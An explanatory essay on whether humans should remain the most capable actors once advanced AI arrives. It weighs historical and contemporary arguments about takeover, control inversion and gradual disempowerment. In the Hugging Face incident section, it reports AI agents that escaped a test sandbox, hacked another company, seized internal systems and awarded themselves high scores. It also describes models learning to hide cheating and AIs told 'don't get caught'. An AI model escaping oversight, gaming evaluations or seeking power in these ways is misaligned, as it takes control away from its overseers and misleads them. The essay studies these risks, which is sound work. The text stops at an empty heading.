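# Should Humans Remain the Most Capable Actors After Advanced AI Arrives?

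## The claim and the terms it uses

Human primacy is the condition in which humans, with their tools and institutions, remain the most capable actors. An actor can be a person, a group or a machine, and the most capable actor is the one best able, with its tools, to achieve its aims across most important domains. Humans have long held that position and seldom had reason to name it before the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the large AI companies openly aim to build systems that match or outperform people at nearly all tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

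Some writers think this would be a mistake for everyone, including the builders. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, uses the phrase "human primacy" in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. The title refers to an expectation, common in the industry but rarely stated, that human primacy will end. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should stop companies from building such machines at all. By November 2026, researchers and executives were arguing in public about "handoverism", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Being Against Handoverism* as planning to let AIs take charge. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), published in *Time*, warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

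In one sentence, the claim is that every human party, including the people who build AI, does better if humans remain the most capable actors than it could expect to do by giving that position up. Call this the mutual-interest argument. It has four premises:

1. The most capable actors decide how conflicts of interest end.
2. People's interests are secure only while people are the most capable actors.
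3. This is true of every human party, so all of them share the interest in keeping the position.
4. Parties who see this can agree to keep the position, and can act on the agreement.

Whether premise 1 makes a substantive claim depends on what "capable" means. If a capable actor is one that can achieve its aims, it tends to win its conflicts, and the premise is nearly a truism. If "capable" means skilled at reasoning, coding or planning, which is roughly what most AI tests measure, the premise is a claim about the world and could be false, since many clever people lose to less clever ones who have more money or soldiers. Anyone who defends premise 1 with the first meaning, and then cites test scores to show that machines are about to overtake us, is using "capable" in two different senses.

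Premise 2 also does not follow from premise 1 alone. Even if machines decided how conflicts end, people would be safe if the machines cared enough about them to decide in their favour. Ball grants that people could live well on the wealth machines produce if the machines held humans in high regard. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs a further claim. One option is that nobody knows how to make such regard reliable, which is a forecast about engineering and might turn out wrong. Another is that depending on someone else's goodwill is not security, however great that goodwill is. No experiment bears on this second claim, and people who agree on every technical fact may still disagree about it.

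The word "only" in premise 2 makes primacy a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Humans were the most capable actors during every recorded war and famine, so primacy alone does not prevent such disasters.

Premises 3 and 4 extend the argument from humanity to actual companies and governments. Ball summarized both in September 2026 when he asked whether he should be jealous that another country will be quicker to build machines that it cannot control either, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). If winning is worthless to the winner, there is little reason to race, and agreement should be easy. But the question only persuades people who already believe that the winner could not control the machines, and a government that thinks it can control them will still think the race is worth winning.

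### Butler, Turing and Good

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". It already contains most of the modern dispute. Butler wrote that machines descend from earlier machines much as species do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He added that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to the human race, and that over the ages humans will find themselves the inferior race.

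Butler then described life under the machines as rather pleasant. People would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. He expected machines to be kind because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. That reason holds only until machines can reproduce without help, and Butler noted that people were working to bring that about. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Despite the playful tone (he imagines the courtship of steam engines), he stated the main objection to premise 2, which is that superior machines might treat us well. He also gave a serious reply, that good treatment based on our usefulness would last only while we remained useful.

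Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, spoke in 1951 of machines taking control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him supposing that same year that people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing thought that even then humans as a species should feel "greatly humbled", so he saw being outclassed as a loss even if people could still switch the machines off.

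The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) described the mechanism that later writers have worried about most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The usual name for this loop today is recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd because people would be relying on the machine for instructions on how to control it.

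### Which humans?

Whether humans still lead depends on which humans one has in mind, and "humans remain the most capable" has at least four readings.

The first reading compares an unaided person, without tools, to the best machine. Aguirre lists Go, chess, poker and drone racing as places where AI is already superhuman. Mathematics may be joining them. Zvi, in *AI #189*, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per question. But Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. On this reading, then, humans have already lost part of the lead. The reading was never very interesting, though, because people have always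 protected their interests with tools and with other people. The three readings that allow for both are the ones worth arguing about.

The next candidate is humans with tool AI. Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI is powerful at set tasks but lacks the combination of generality and autonomy that would let it replace human decision-makers. This version of the claim compares a person using such tools with an AI working alone, and people keep the lead as long as the person adds something. Ball imagines a company where the person no longer does. Its AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing better than human rivals who use AI themselves. Human involvement there only slows the business down, so managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up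 control. The person's contribution is harder to judge in real cases. Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, jointly to Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge. If the proof stands, a person and an AI have done something no person had managed alone, but the joint credit doesn't show how much the person contributed, which is what matters for human primacy.

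A third reading compares AI with human institutions. A machine might outdo every individual and still fall well short of a government or a large firm, which pools the work of thousands of people and can tax, sue or arrest. This sets a very high bar for AI. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, asks CBS News' readers to imagine AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. On this reading, it is hard to decide which institutions count as human. Ball's company could have human shareholders and a human name on the door, but if machines make every decision inside it, its success is poor evidence that humans remain capable. An institution should count as human only where the decisions of people inside it take effect.

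Lastly, people might keep up by changing themselves, through genetic engineering, drugs or electronic implants. But Aguirre lists human bioengineering, alongside nuclear technologies and weapons of mass destruction, among the practices that societies have chosen to limit, and he cites those limits with approval. Enhancement also conflicts with the idea of a shared interest, because it would presumably reach some people before others. For everybody else, the most capable actors would then be strangers with their own aims, and premise 1 applies to those strangers just as it does to machines.

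By late 2026, measurements showed AI improving very fast but still falling short of human judgement. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 a month earlier. The non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports this figure and adds that human researchers remain in control of the process. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent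 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. AI does much worse at open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on less clear-cut research tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office to see whether they could replace its staff, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the answer as "not yet". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

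In his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026), Ball says he does not think METR's finding means that Good's explosion has started, and his reasons bear on the tool reading. He separates weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the rails for further railways, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its own successor. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that humans very often did the specifying. People using tools still improve AI under weak recursion, whereas strong recursion would mean that they were no longer needed. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, so Ball's description may soon be out of date.

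### Primacy is not control

Human control means that human decisions about AI and society take effect, whether or not humans are the more capable party. Control and primacy don't always occur together, though people often conflate them.

One party can control another that is more skilled. A company's board hires a chief executive because she is better at running the company than any of the directors. They know less than she does about the product, the customers and the staff, but they set her goals and can vote to dismiss her.

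If the executive refused to go, the bank would stop honouring her signature, a court would side with the board, and eventually somebody would escort her from the building. Each of these institutions is far more powerful than one executive, however gifted, and without them the board could not enforce its decision. So the example shows that people can direct an agent more skilled than they are, but not that they could go on doing so if the agent also outmatched the banks, the courts and the police.

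Humans can also have primacy without control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Those agents were not more capable than human society, but for a while they were doing things that nobody in charge had decided on.

If control could last without primacy, premise 2 would be false as stated, because people could be secure under their own decisions even if machines outdid them at everything. Ball emphasises control, arguing that humans should hold it over AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and he favours laws to enforce this worldwide. Aguirre argues that people could not meaningfully control a superhuman general AI because they could neither understand nor predict it. If he is right, people can dependably keep control only by keeping primacy, and the distinction between the two matters mainly for less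 capable machines.

### Whose interests?

The mutual-interest argument is about each human party separately. Even if primacy is good for humanity as a whole, premise 3 holds only if primacy is better for each party, whether a company, a government or a hospital patient, than what that party could expect from giving it up.

Humanity as a whole includes everyone not yet born, and extinction is about the worst thing that can happen to it. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Everyone shares an interest in avoiding that outcome, since it would kill his colleagues and the company's shareholders along with everyone else.

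People now alive have a narrower interest. A treatment that arrives in thirty years would greatly benefit humanity but come too late for someone who will die in five. That person might reasonably accept a risk that humanity, which can wait, should refuse.

The differences are greater between particular groups of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, fears what happens if the companies succeed in controlling superintelligence, because the machines would then obey "a tiny handful of people". Humans would technically still have control, but nearly all of them would have lost their say, while the handful might be quite content. Premise 3 fails for the handful unless they expect to lose control of the machines too.

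Even a policy of protecting human primacy could favour some people over others. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the Harvard lecture in the Harvard Salient, says that Ball proposed restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The critic, who shares Ball's attachment to human primacy, objects that this would give a monopoly to a few technology companies, presumably including Ball's employer.

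## Whether greater capability brings power over others

According to premise 1, the most capable actors decide how conflicts of interest end. This is a substantive claim only if "capable" means skilled rather than powerful. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money, soldiers, votes and access to computers all count. So premise 1 holds only if skilled actors reliably gain such resources, even when the people who have them want to keep them.

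### The second-species argument

The most familiar argument for premise 1 compares people with other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive depends on what people do with their forests. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines, and called this "the gorilla problem". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep control. If the AIs do not want to obey, he thought, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) collects versions of this argument and summarizes them as the claim that humans dominate other animals because they think better, AI will think better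 than humans, and so humans will lose control of the future.

Put that briefly, the argument has a gap, because thinking better than someone is not the same as acting against them. Ngo's "if" is there for a reason. Written out, the argument needs five steps:

1. Humans decide the fate of other species because humans think better.
2. Developers will build AI that thinks better than humans.
3. This AI will have aims of its own and will act on them.
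4. Some of those aims will conflict with human aims.
5. Therefore AI will decide the fate of humans.

The claim about thinking is only partly right. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have never dominated them in any obvious sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People may dominate because they talk, write things down and inherit the tools of earlier generations. This is a good objection to an argument about raw intelligence, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because language models learn from the written record of human culture, and Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could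 form groups and build their own technology.

His more serious doubt about the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI and what to let it do. He calls the species argument suggestive but "far from airtight", and bases his own case on what AI systems would aim for.

Joe Carlsmith hypothesizes that an agent that plans well and understands its situation will by default have reason to gain and keep power, whatever its goals, because power helps with almost any objective. He contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. Aguirre makes a similar point about companies in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. A company pursuing profit acquires political influence to weaken regulation and becomes secretive to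 keep outsiders from interfering, without anyone having to make power one of its goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI that repeatedly succeeded by gaining power might come to seek it for its own sake, though the paper describes the premises of its argument as plausible, not certain.

Such aims lead to conflict where one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) gives military power as an example. It also notes that people would probably use their power to disable or correct a misaligned AI, so such an AI would have a reason to disempower them first. But powerful rivals don't always fight until one is defeated. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to look for other ways they come to coexist. For instance, states that can badly hurt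 each other often leave each other alone. That peace depends on each side being able to do damage, so it would protect people fairly well while the gap in capability was small, but less as the gap widened.

In 2021 Carlsmith, one of the argument's most careful defenders, estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe through this route by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He therefore still thought that at least one step in the argument would probably not hold by 2070.

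### Control Inversion

The second-species argument treats AI as a rival. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people would lose power even to a superintelligence that began on their side. He says control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks superintelligence would make such control impossible or meaningless.

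His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the office, or ten ordinary working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who finds the analogy "quite persuasive", writes in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff mean well but can't stop for weeks whenever something needs her signature, so they find ways round her and authority passes to them.

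Complexity makes her position worse. She couldn't have followed the company's decisions even at full speed, and the summary she reads each morning is written by the people who made them. If the company's aims diverge from hers, she depends on the company to tell her. Aguirre describes an even more extreme case, in which an AI is loyally committed to the will of its creator, a potted fern that can answer one question a week. The AI has to decide almost everything itself. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them.

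Aguirre writes that autonomous AI agents would absorb power rather than grant it. A tool helps its owner carry out decisions, but an autonomous agent is most useful when it also makes them. Its owner therefore gains something from each decision he hands over, and has fewer left to make. Competition makes him hand them over faster. Aguirre describes a military commander whose adversary also has AI, and whose own system repeatedly gives him good advice until his job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead".

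If Aguirre is right, developers gain nothing by winning the race to superintelligence, because the race only determines who lets it loose. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reaches a similar result in a formal model. In the model, a machine built to accumulate power puts all its resources into getting more and returns nothing to the weaker agent that switched it on. An agent that understood this would leave the machine off, and the model applies even if that agent is an AI. Companies that continue developing superintelligence presumably expect to benefit from it.

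The weak point in the slow-executive analogy is the assumption that owners must keep up with what they own. Someone with a pension fund may own small parts of a thousand companies, follow none of them and still get paid, because auditors, regulators and courts keep the managers more or less honest. A patient under anaesthetic can't supervise the surgeon at all. People who are slow, ignorant or unconscious can keep their rights if somebody who understands the agent will enforce them. No human could do that with a superintelligence, so the enforcers would have to be other AIs, which people would then have to control. Aguirre allows that people might be able to control a superintelligence made of formally verified systems (software with a mathematical proof of how it behaves) if its developers took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete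 reversal of current practice.

### Intelligence without ambition

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that intelligence doesn't determine what an entity wants. Two equally intelligent entities could have opposite goals or do nothing. On this view, people and gorillas compete because natural selection made them selfish, but AI develops more like dogs. AI companies decide which models to release and train away behaviour that customers dislike, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce and remove the ones that bite. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has objected that competition between companies and between armies is itself natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The article replies that buyers want friendly and reliable AI, so competition mostly favours docility.

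A better reply starts from Darwin's remark, quoted in the article, that man "can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers have the same problem, because they reward behaviour that looks good to them, and a model that behaves well can look exactly like one that cheats undetected. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, said in November 2026 that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Dog breeders seldom face such cheating, because a dog doesn't know what the breeder is checking for.

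Carlsmith's hypothesis also survives the objection, because it never assumed a wish to dominate.

### Resources, law and numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, challenge premise 1 more directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Likewise, an AI system can do only what its access to the world allows. Businesses can withhold that access until a system has proved reliable in less important work, and can use ordinary safety engineering methods such as monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, slowly enough for institutions to take these precautions.

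The objection that greater capability does not by itself bring power over others has considerable merit. Even the best lawyer in a country can't evict a tenant without a court order, and a brilliant general can't conquer territory without an army.

The usual reply is that a capable actor can use its skill to gain the resources it lacks. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites Hernán Cortés, who led a small expedition against the far more numerous Aztecs and won through timing, terror and alliances with their discontented subjects. But most of the fighters who besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 were his indigenous allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Cortés still needed numbers, and he got them by persuading other people to fight for him. Christiano imagines an AI doing something similar. In his scenario, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de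 OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), an AI takes over one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each gain making the next one easier.

People may not outnumber AIs for long. Christiano thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents, each better than the best humans at almost everything. The law is a stronger defence than numbers, but it depends on officials, records and computers, and his second lecture lists hacking and persuasion among the advantages AIs would have.

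Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill alone is not power. But their optimism also requires people to keep withholding access from AI systems that would make more money or win more battles if they had it. That prediction about managers and generals could easily be wrong, even if everything they say about intelligence is true.

### When the less able stay in charge

Less capable people routinely direct more capable ones, as company boards do with chief executives and elected politicians do with experts. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who knew much more about war than Truman did and was extremely popular. MacArthur gave up his command because his army took its orders from his successor.

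The arrangement has also failed badly. Sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite cavalry called Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks helped defeat a French crusade, and within weeks they killed the new sultan, who had been promoting his own followers over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Truman could have sent somebody to remove MacArthur, but the sultans had no other force strong enough to punish the Mamluks.

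Regents are a cleaner comparison, because the gap in ability between an adult and a small child is about the same everywhere. Wang Mang, who governed China for a child emperor, filled the court with his supporters and took the throne for himself in 9 CE. Philippe d'Orléans governed France for the young Louis XV and gave up the regency in 1723, when the king came of age. French law fixed the date, and the regent's rivals at home and in Spain would have had good reason to resist if he had ignored it. Neither child could have defended his throne, but Louis was protected because other powerful people had their own reasons to want the rules kept.

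A board can also lose the support it depends on. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal authority had not changed, but the people whose cooperation it needed had sided with him.

In each case, the less able party stayed in charge only while it had people who were willing and able to enforce its decisions and whom the more able party didn't control. This is mildly encouraging about AI in the near term, because people still run the courts, the banks and the power stations. It is also a reason for caution about where to use AI, because a government that relies on AI for its army and cyber defences is closer to the position of the sultans than to Truman's. The enforcers in these cases were all humans dealing with other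 humans of roughly their own intelligence, so we can't infer whether any human institution could restrain a superintelligence.

A weaker party with no one to enforce its protection may still be safe if the stronger one needs it. A beekeeper, for example, could destroy a hive in minutes, but she houses the bees, treats their diseases and feeds them through a hard winter because they make honey and pollinate crops. The bees get some security but no say in anything. She takes the honey, replaces the queen and moves the hive when an orchard pays her to. If somebody invented a cheap machine that pollinated better, many hives would lose their keeper. People might live safely among superior machines on similar terms, for as long as the machines needed them. (They could also lose their influence without any conflict, because nobody needed their work.) Butler gave much the same reply to his own pleasant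 picture of life under the machines.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about how AI systems behave when their aims conflict with ours came from laboratory tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious flaws, not that the risk is low. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

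The July 2026 incident had effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing new models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Christiano's account, as reported by El Diario de Sonora, the models found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks and that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about the evaluation. In less than a week, they had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

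This is evidence for two steps of the second-species argument. The agents pursued something their developers had not intended, and it brought them into conflict with the developers. They also gained power, in Bales's sense, over computers whose owners had never meant to give it to them. This counts against the view that an AI has only the access people grant it.

The episode is much weaker evidence that AI would seek power over people, or could keep it. Christiano says that the agents followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt, but that they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely, because high marks were enough for them. Once OpenAI's staff worked out what was happening, they moved to contain the agents. The staff still controlled the buildings and the electricity supply, and had the law on their side.

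Christiano worries about the same failure in the AI systems of 2028, which might be able to keep what they had taken. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi finds this plausible but suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could escalate. He lists several milder outcomes. An AI might get its reward and not care about controlling anything further, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

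### Christiano's forecast

Christiano set out his case in the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto over three nights from 9 November 2026, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's foundation. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth as humans do today. He says anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He sees a "high risk" of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months.

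His best-known estimate is that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. El Diario de Sonora left out that condition and presented the coin flip as his forecast for the next few years. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to go that fast, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, without giving a figure. He also told his audience that he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion.

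His estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the November interview that Zvi summarises, he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and was significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. These figures are roughly consistent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence built in haste leads to a takeover half the time, the one-year risk at full speed is half of a third, or about 17%.

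The main change in between seems to be in his view of how fast AI is improving. Infobae reports that over two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he has little confidence in the data and complained that the companies hold the key information. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus among those who doubt that disaster is close. Marcus sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, but he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. The two men disagree less than it might seem, since people could survive a takeover.

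Christiano's own estimates also count against the strongest form of premise 1. He would give roughly even odds of no takeover even if developers went as fast as they could, so he does not think the more capable party always ends up in charge.

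## Whether people keep influence when their work is no longer needed

Christiano's even odds allow for many futures in which no AI turns against people. Premise 2 implies that people would be insecure in those futures too, because they would no longer be the most capable actors. To test this, suppose that every AI system does what its owner asks, but companies, armies and governments find, one job at a time, that machines do the work better or more cheaply than people.

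*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence if their work is no longer needed. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence is the larger reason. Economies, states and cultures cannot run without people's labour, taxes, military service and attention, so they have had to keep people fairly healthy, educated and cooperative. Because nobody has seen a modern society without this dependence, it is easy to mistake for goodwill.

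### Economies, states and cultures

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and labour has received about 60% of that output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays for their work. If machines do the work, companies will produce for whoever has the money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while a growing share of the economy goes into running and expanding AI. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is growing. This could happen even if the machines obeyed their owners throughout, because the owners had told them to expand.

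States have needed people for money and for force. The historian Charles Tilly argued that governments that wanted taxes and soldiers had reason to become more responsive to the people who supplied them. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd overthrows him. A government that gets its revenue by taxing AI profits and patrols its cities with machines has much less to fear from taxpayers or police.

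Culture also depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs and practices as competing for human followers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, pass on and consume culture, a belief could spread even if it harmed its human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out something similar in other companies' models. But Sydney spread largely through people who found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

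Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. The state can regulate companies and voters can restrain the state, but companies can also influence the state, and the state can influence voters. A company that replaces its workers grows richer and can spend more on lobbying for rules that let it replace others. Turning to the government for help makes people more dependent on an institution that has its own reasons to need them less. Workers who ask it for an income come to depend on a government that used to depend on their taxes. If it also polices AI propaganda to protect them, it gains a say over what they hear.

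The paper's main historical case is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. But doctors, courts and voters eventually brought about advertising bans, heavy taxes and a large fall in smoking. So people can also correct harms by influencing policy and public attitudes, at least while they have some leverage.

It is still unknown how strong these pressures are. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which mainly criticizes their account and one other, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt that progress and give people more time, but the incentives would return when progress resumed.

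### A company that its managers only slow down

In an essay that OpenAI published in November 2026, with a note that the views were his own, Dean Ball imagines a company that AI systems run better than any human rivals using AI. The example shows how owners might stop making decisions without anyone forcing them to. The essay gives no figures.

Suppose the managers review 1,000 large decisions a year. The delay costs the company $10 million, but the managers catch 20 mistakes that would have cost $1 million each, so reviewing leaves the company $10 million better off. A few years later the AI makes fewer mistakes, and the managers catch only four. Reviewing still costs $10 million but now saves only $4 million. A rival that has stopped reviewing has $6 million more to spend on cutting prices, and managers who keep reviewing have to justify it to the owners.

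The owners then face the same calculation. They can replace the managers, but they are also slower and less well informed than the AI about strategy, and they expect to lose money each time they overrule it. So they keep their shares and leave the decisions to the AI. An owner who insists on deciding will earn less, and may eventually have to sell to someone who lets the AI decide.

If this happened throughout the economy, Ball thinks, markets might come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people. The machines would need no desires for this to happen. An instruction to increase production is enough to make an AI order chips and electricity, largely from other companies run in the same way. (Legal rights to own property would let machines spend on their own account as well.)

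The example assumes that human judgement eventually adds nothing. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts the opposite for a world where AI is far more advanced than today but falls short of superintelligence. Controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs. In the example, the managers would keep finding expensive mistakes because companies would keep giving AI harder things to do. Companies' records could help settle this by showing how often human reviewers overruled an AI and how often they were right.

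Competition is also weaker in some industries than in Ball's example. A water company with no rivals can keep slow managers without losing customers. A government can also require human review from every company in a market. Aviation regulators, for example, require two pilots on large passenger flights, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. This works only while the regulator can reach every competitor. Ball wants people to resist the outcome he describes, and The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the AI industry share an intuition that it is inevitable, not a belief that it is good.

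### Selection among AI systems

Even if every AI system starts out obedient, competition may change which kinds of system survive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, so it can happen without DNA. AI meets all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones or on a rival's success, and drop those that sell badly.

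Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Supervision declines in a similar way. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions can start simply asking for a new campaign. Vaguer tasks require wider powers, and in time the AI has access to bank accounts and can hire and fire people. Both changes can happen without anyone wanting an AI that breaks the law or controls the payroll.

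He expects the most influential AI systems to be "selfish", but he defines the word broadly. An AI that puts a person out of work often counts as selfish even if it doesn't intend to do so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also calls an AI selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that people happen to understand less well. Under this definition, the claim that selection favours selfish AI mostly means that useful AI will spread and displace people, which few would dispute.

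Hendrycks also makes the more worrying prediction that the AI systems that spread will deceive people and seek power. Whether they do depends on what customers and regulators punish. If an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and investigators catch one in ten, a company profits more by telling its AI to obey the law once the fine exceeds $10 million. If the AI gets better at hiding its tracks and investigators catch only one in twenty, the fine must exceed $20 million. Governments can therefore influence which systems spread as long as their investigators keep up with those systems. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could also prevent the competition that drives this selection, although he calls the degree required unprecedented.

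### Comparative advantage

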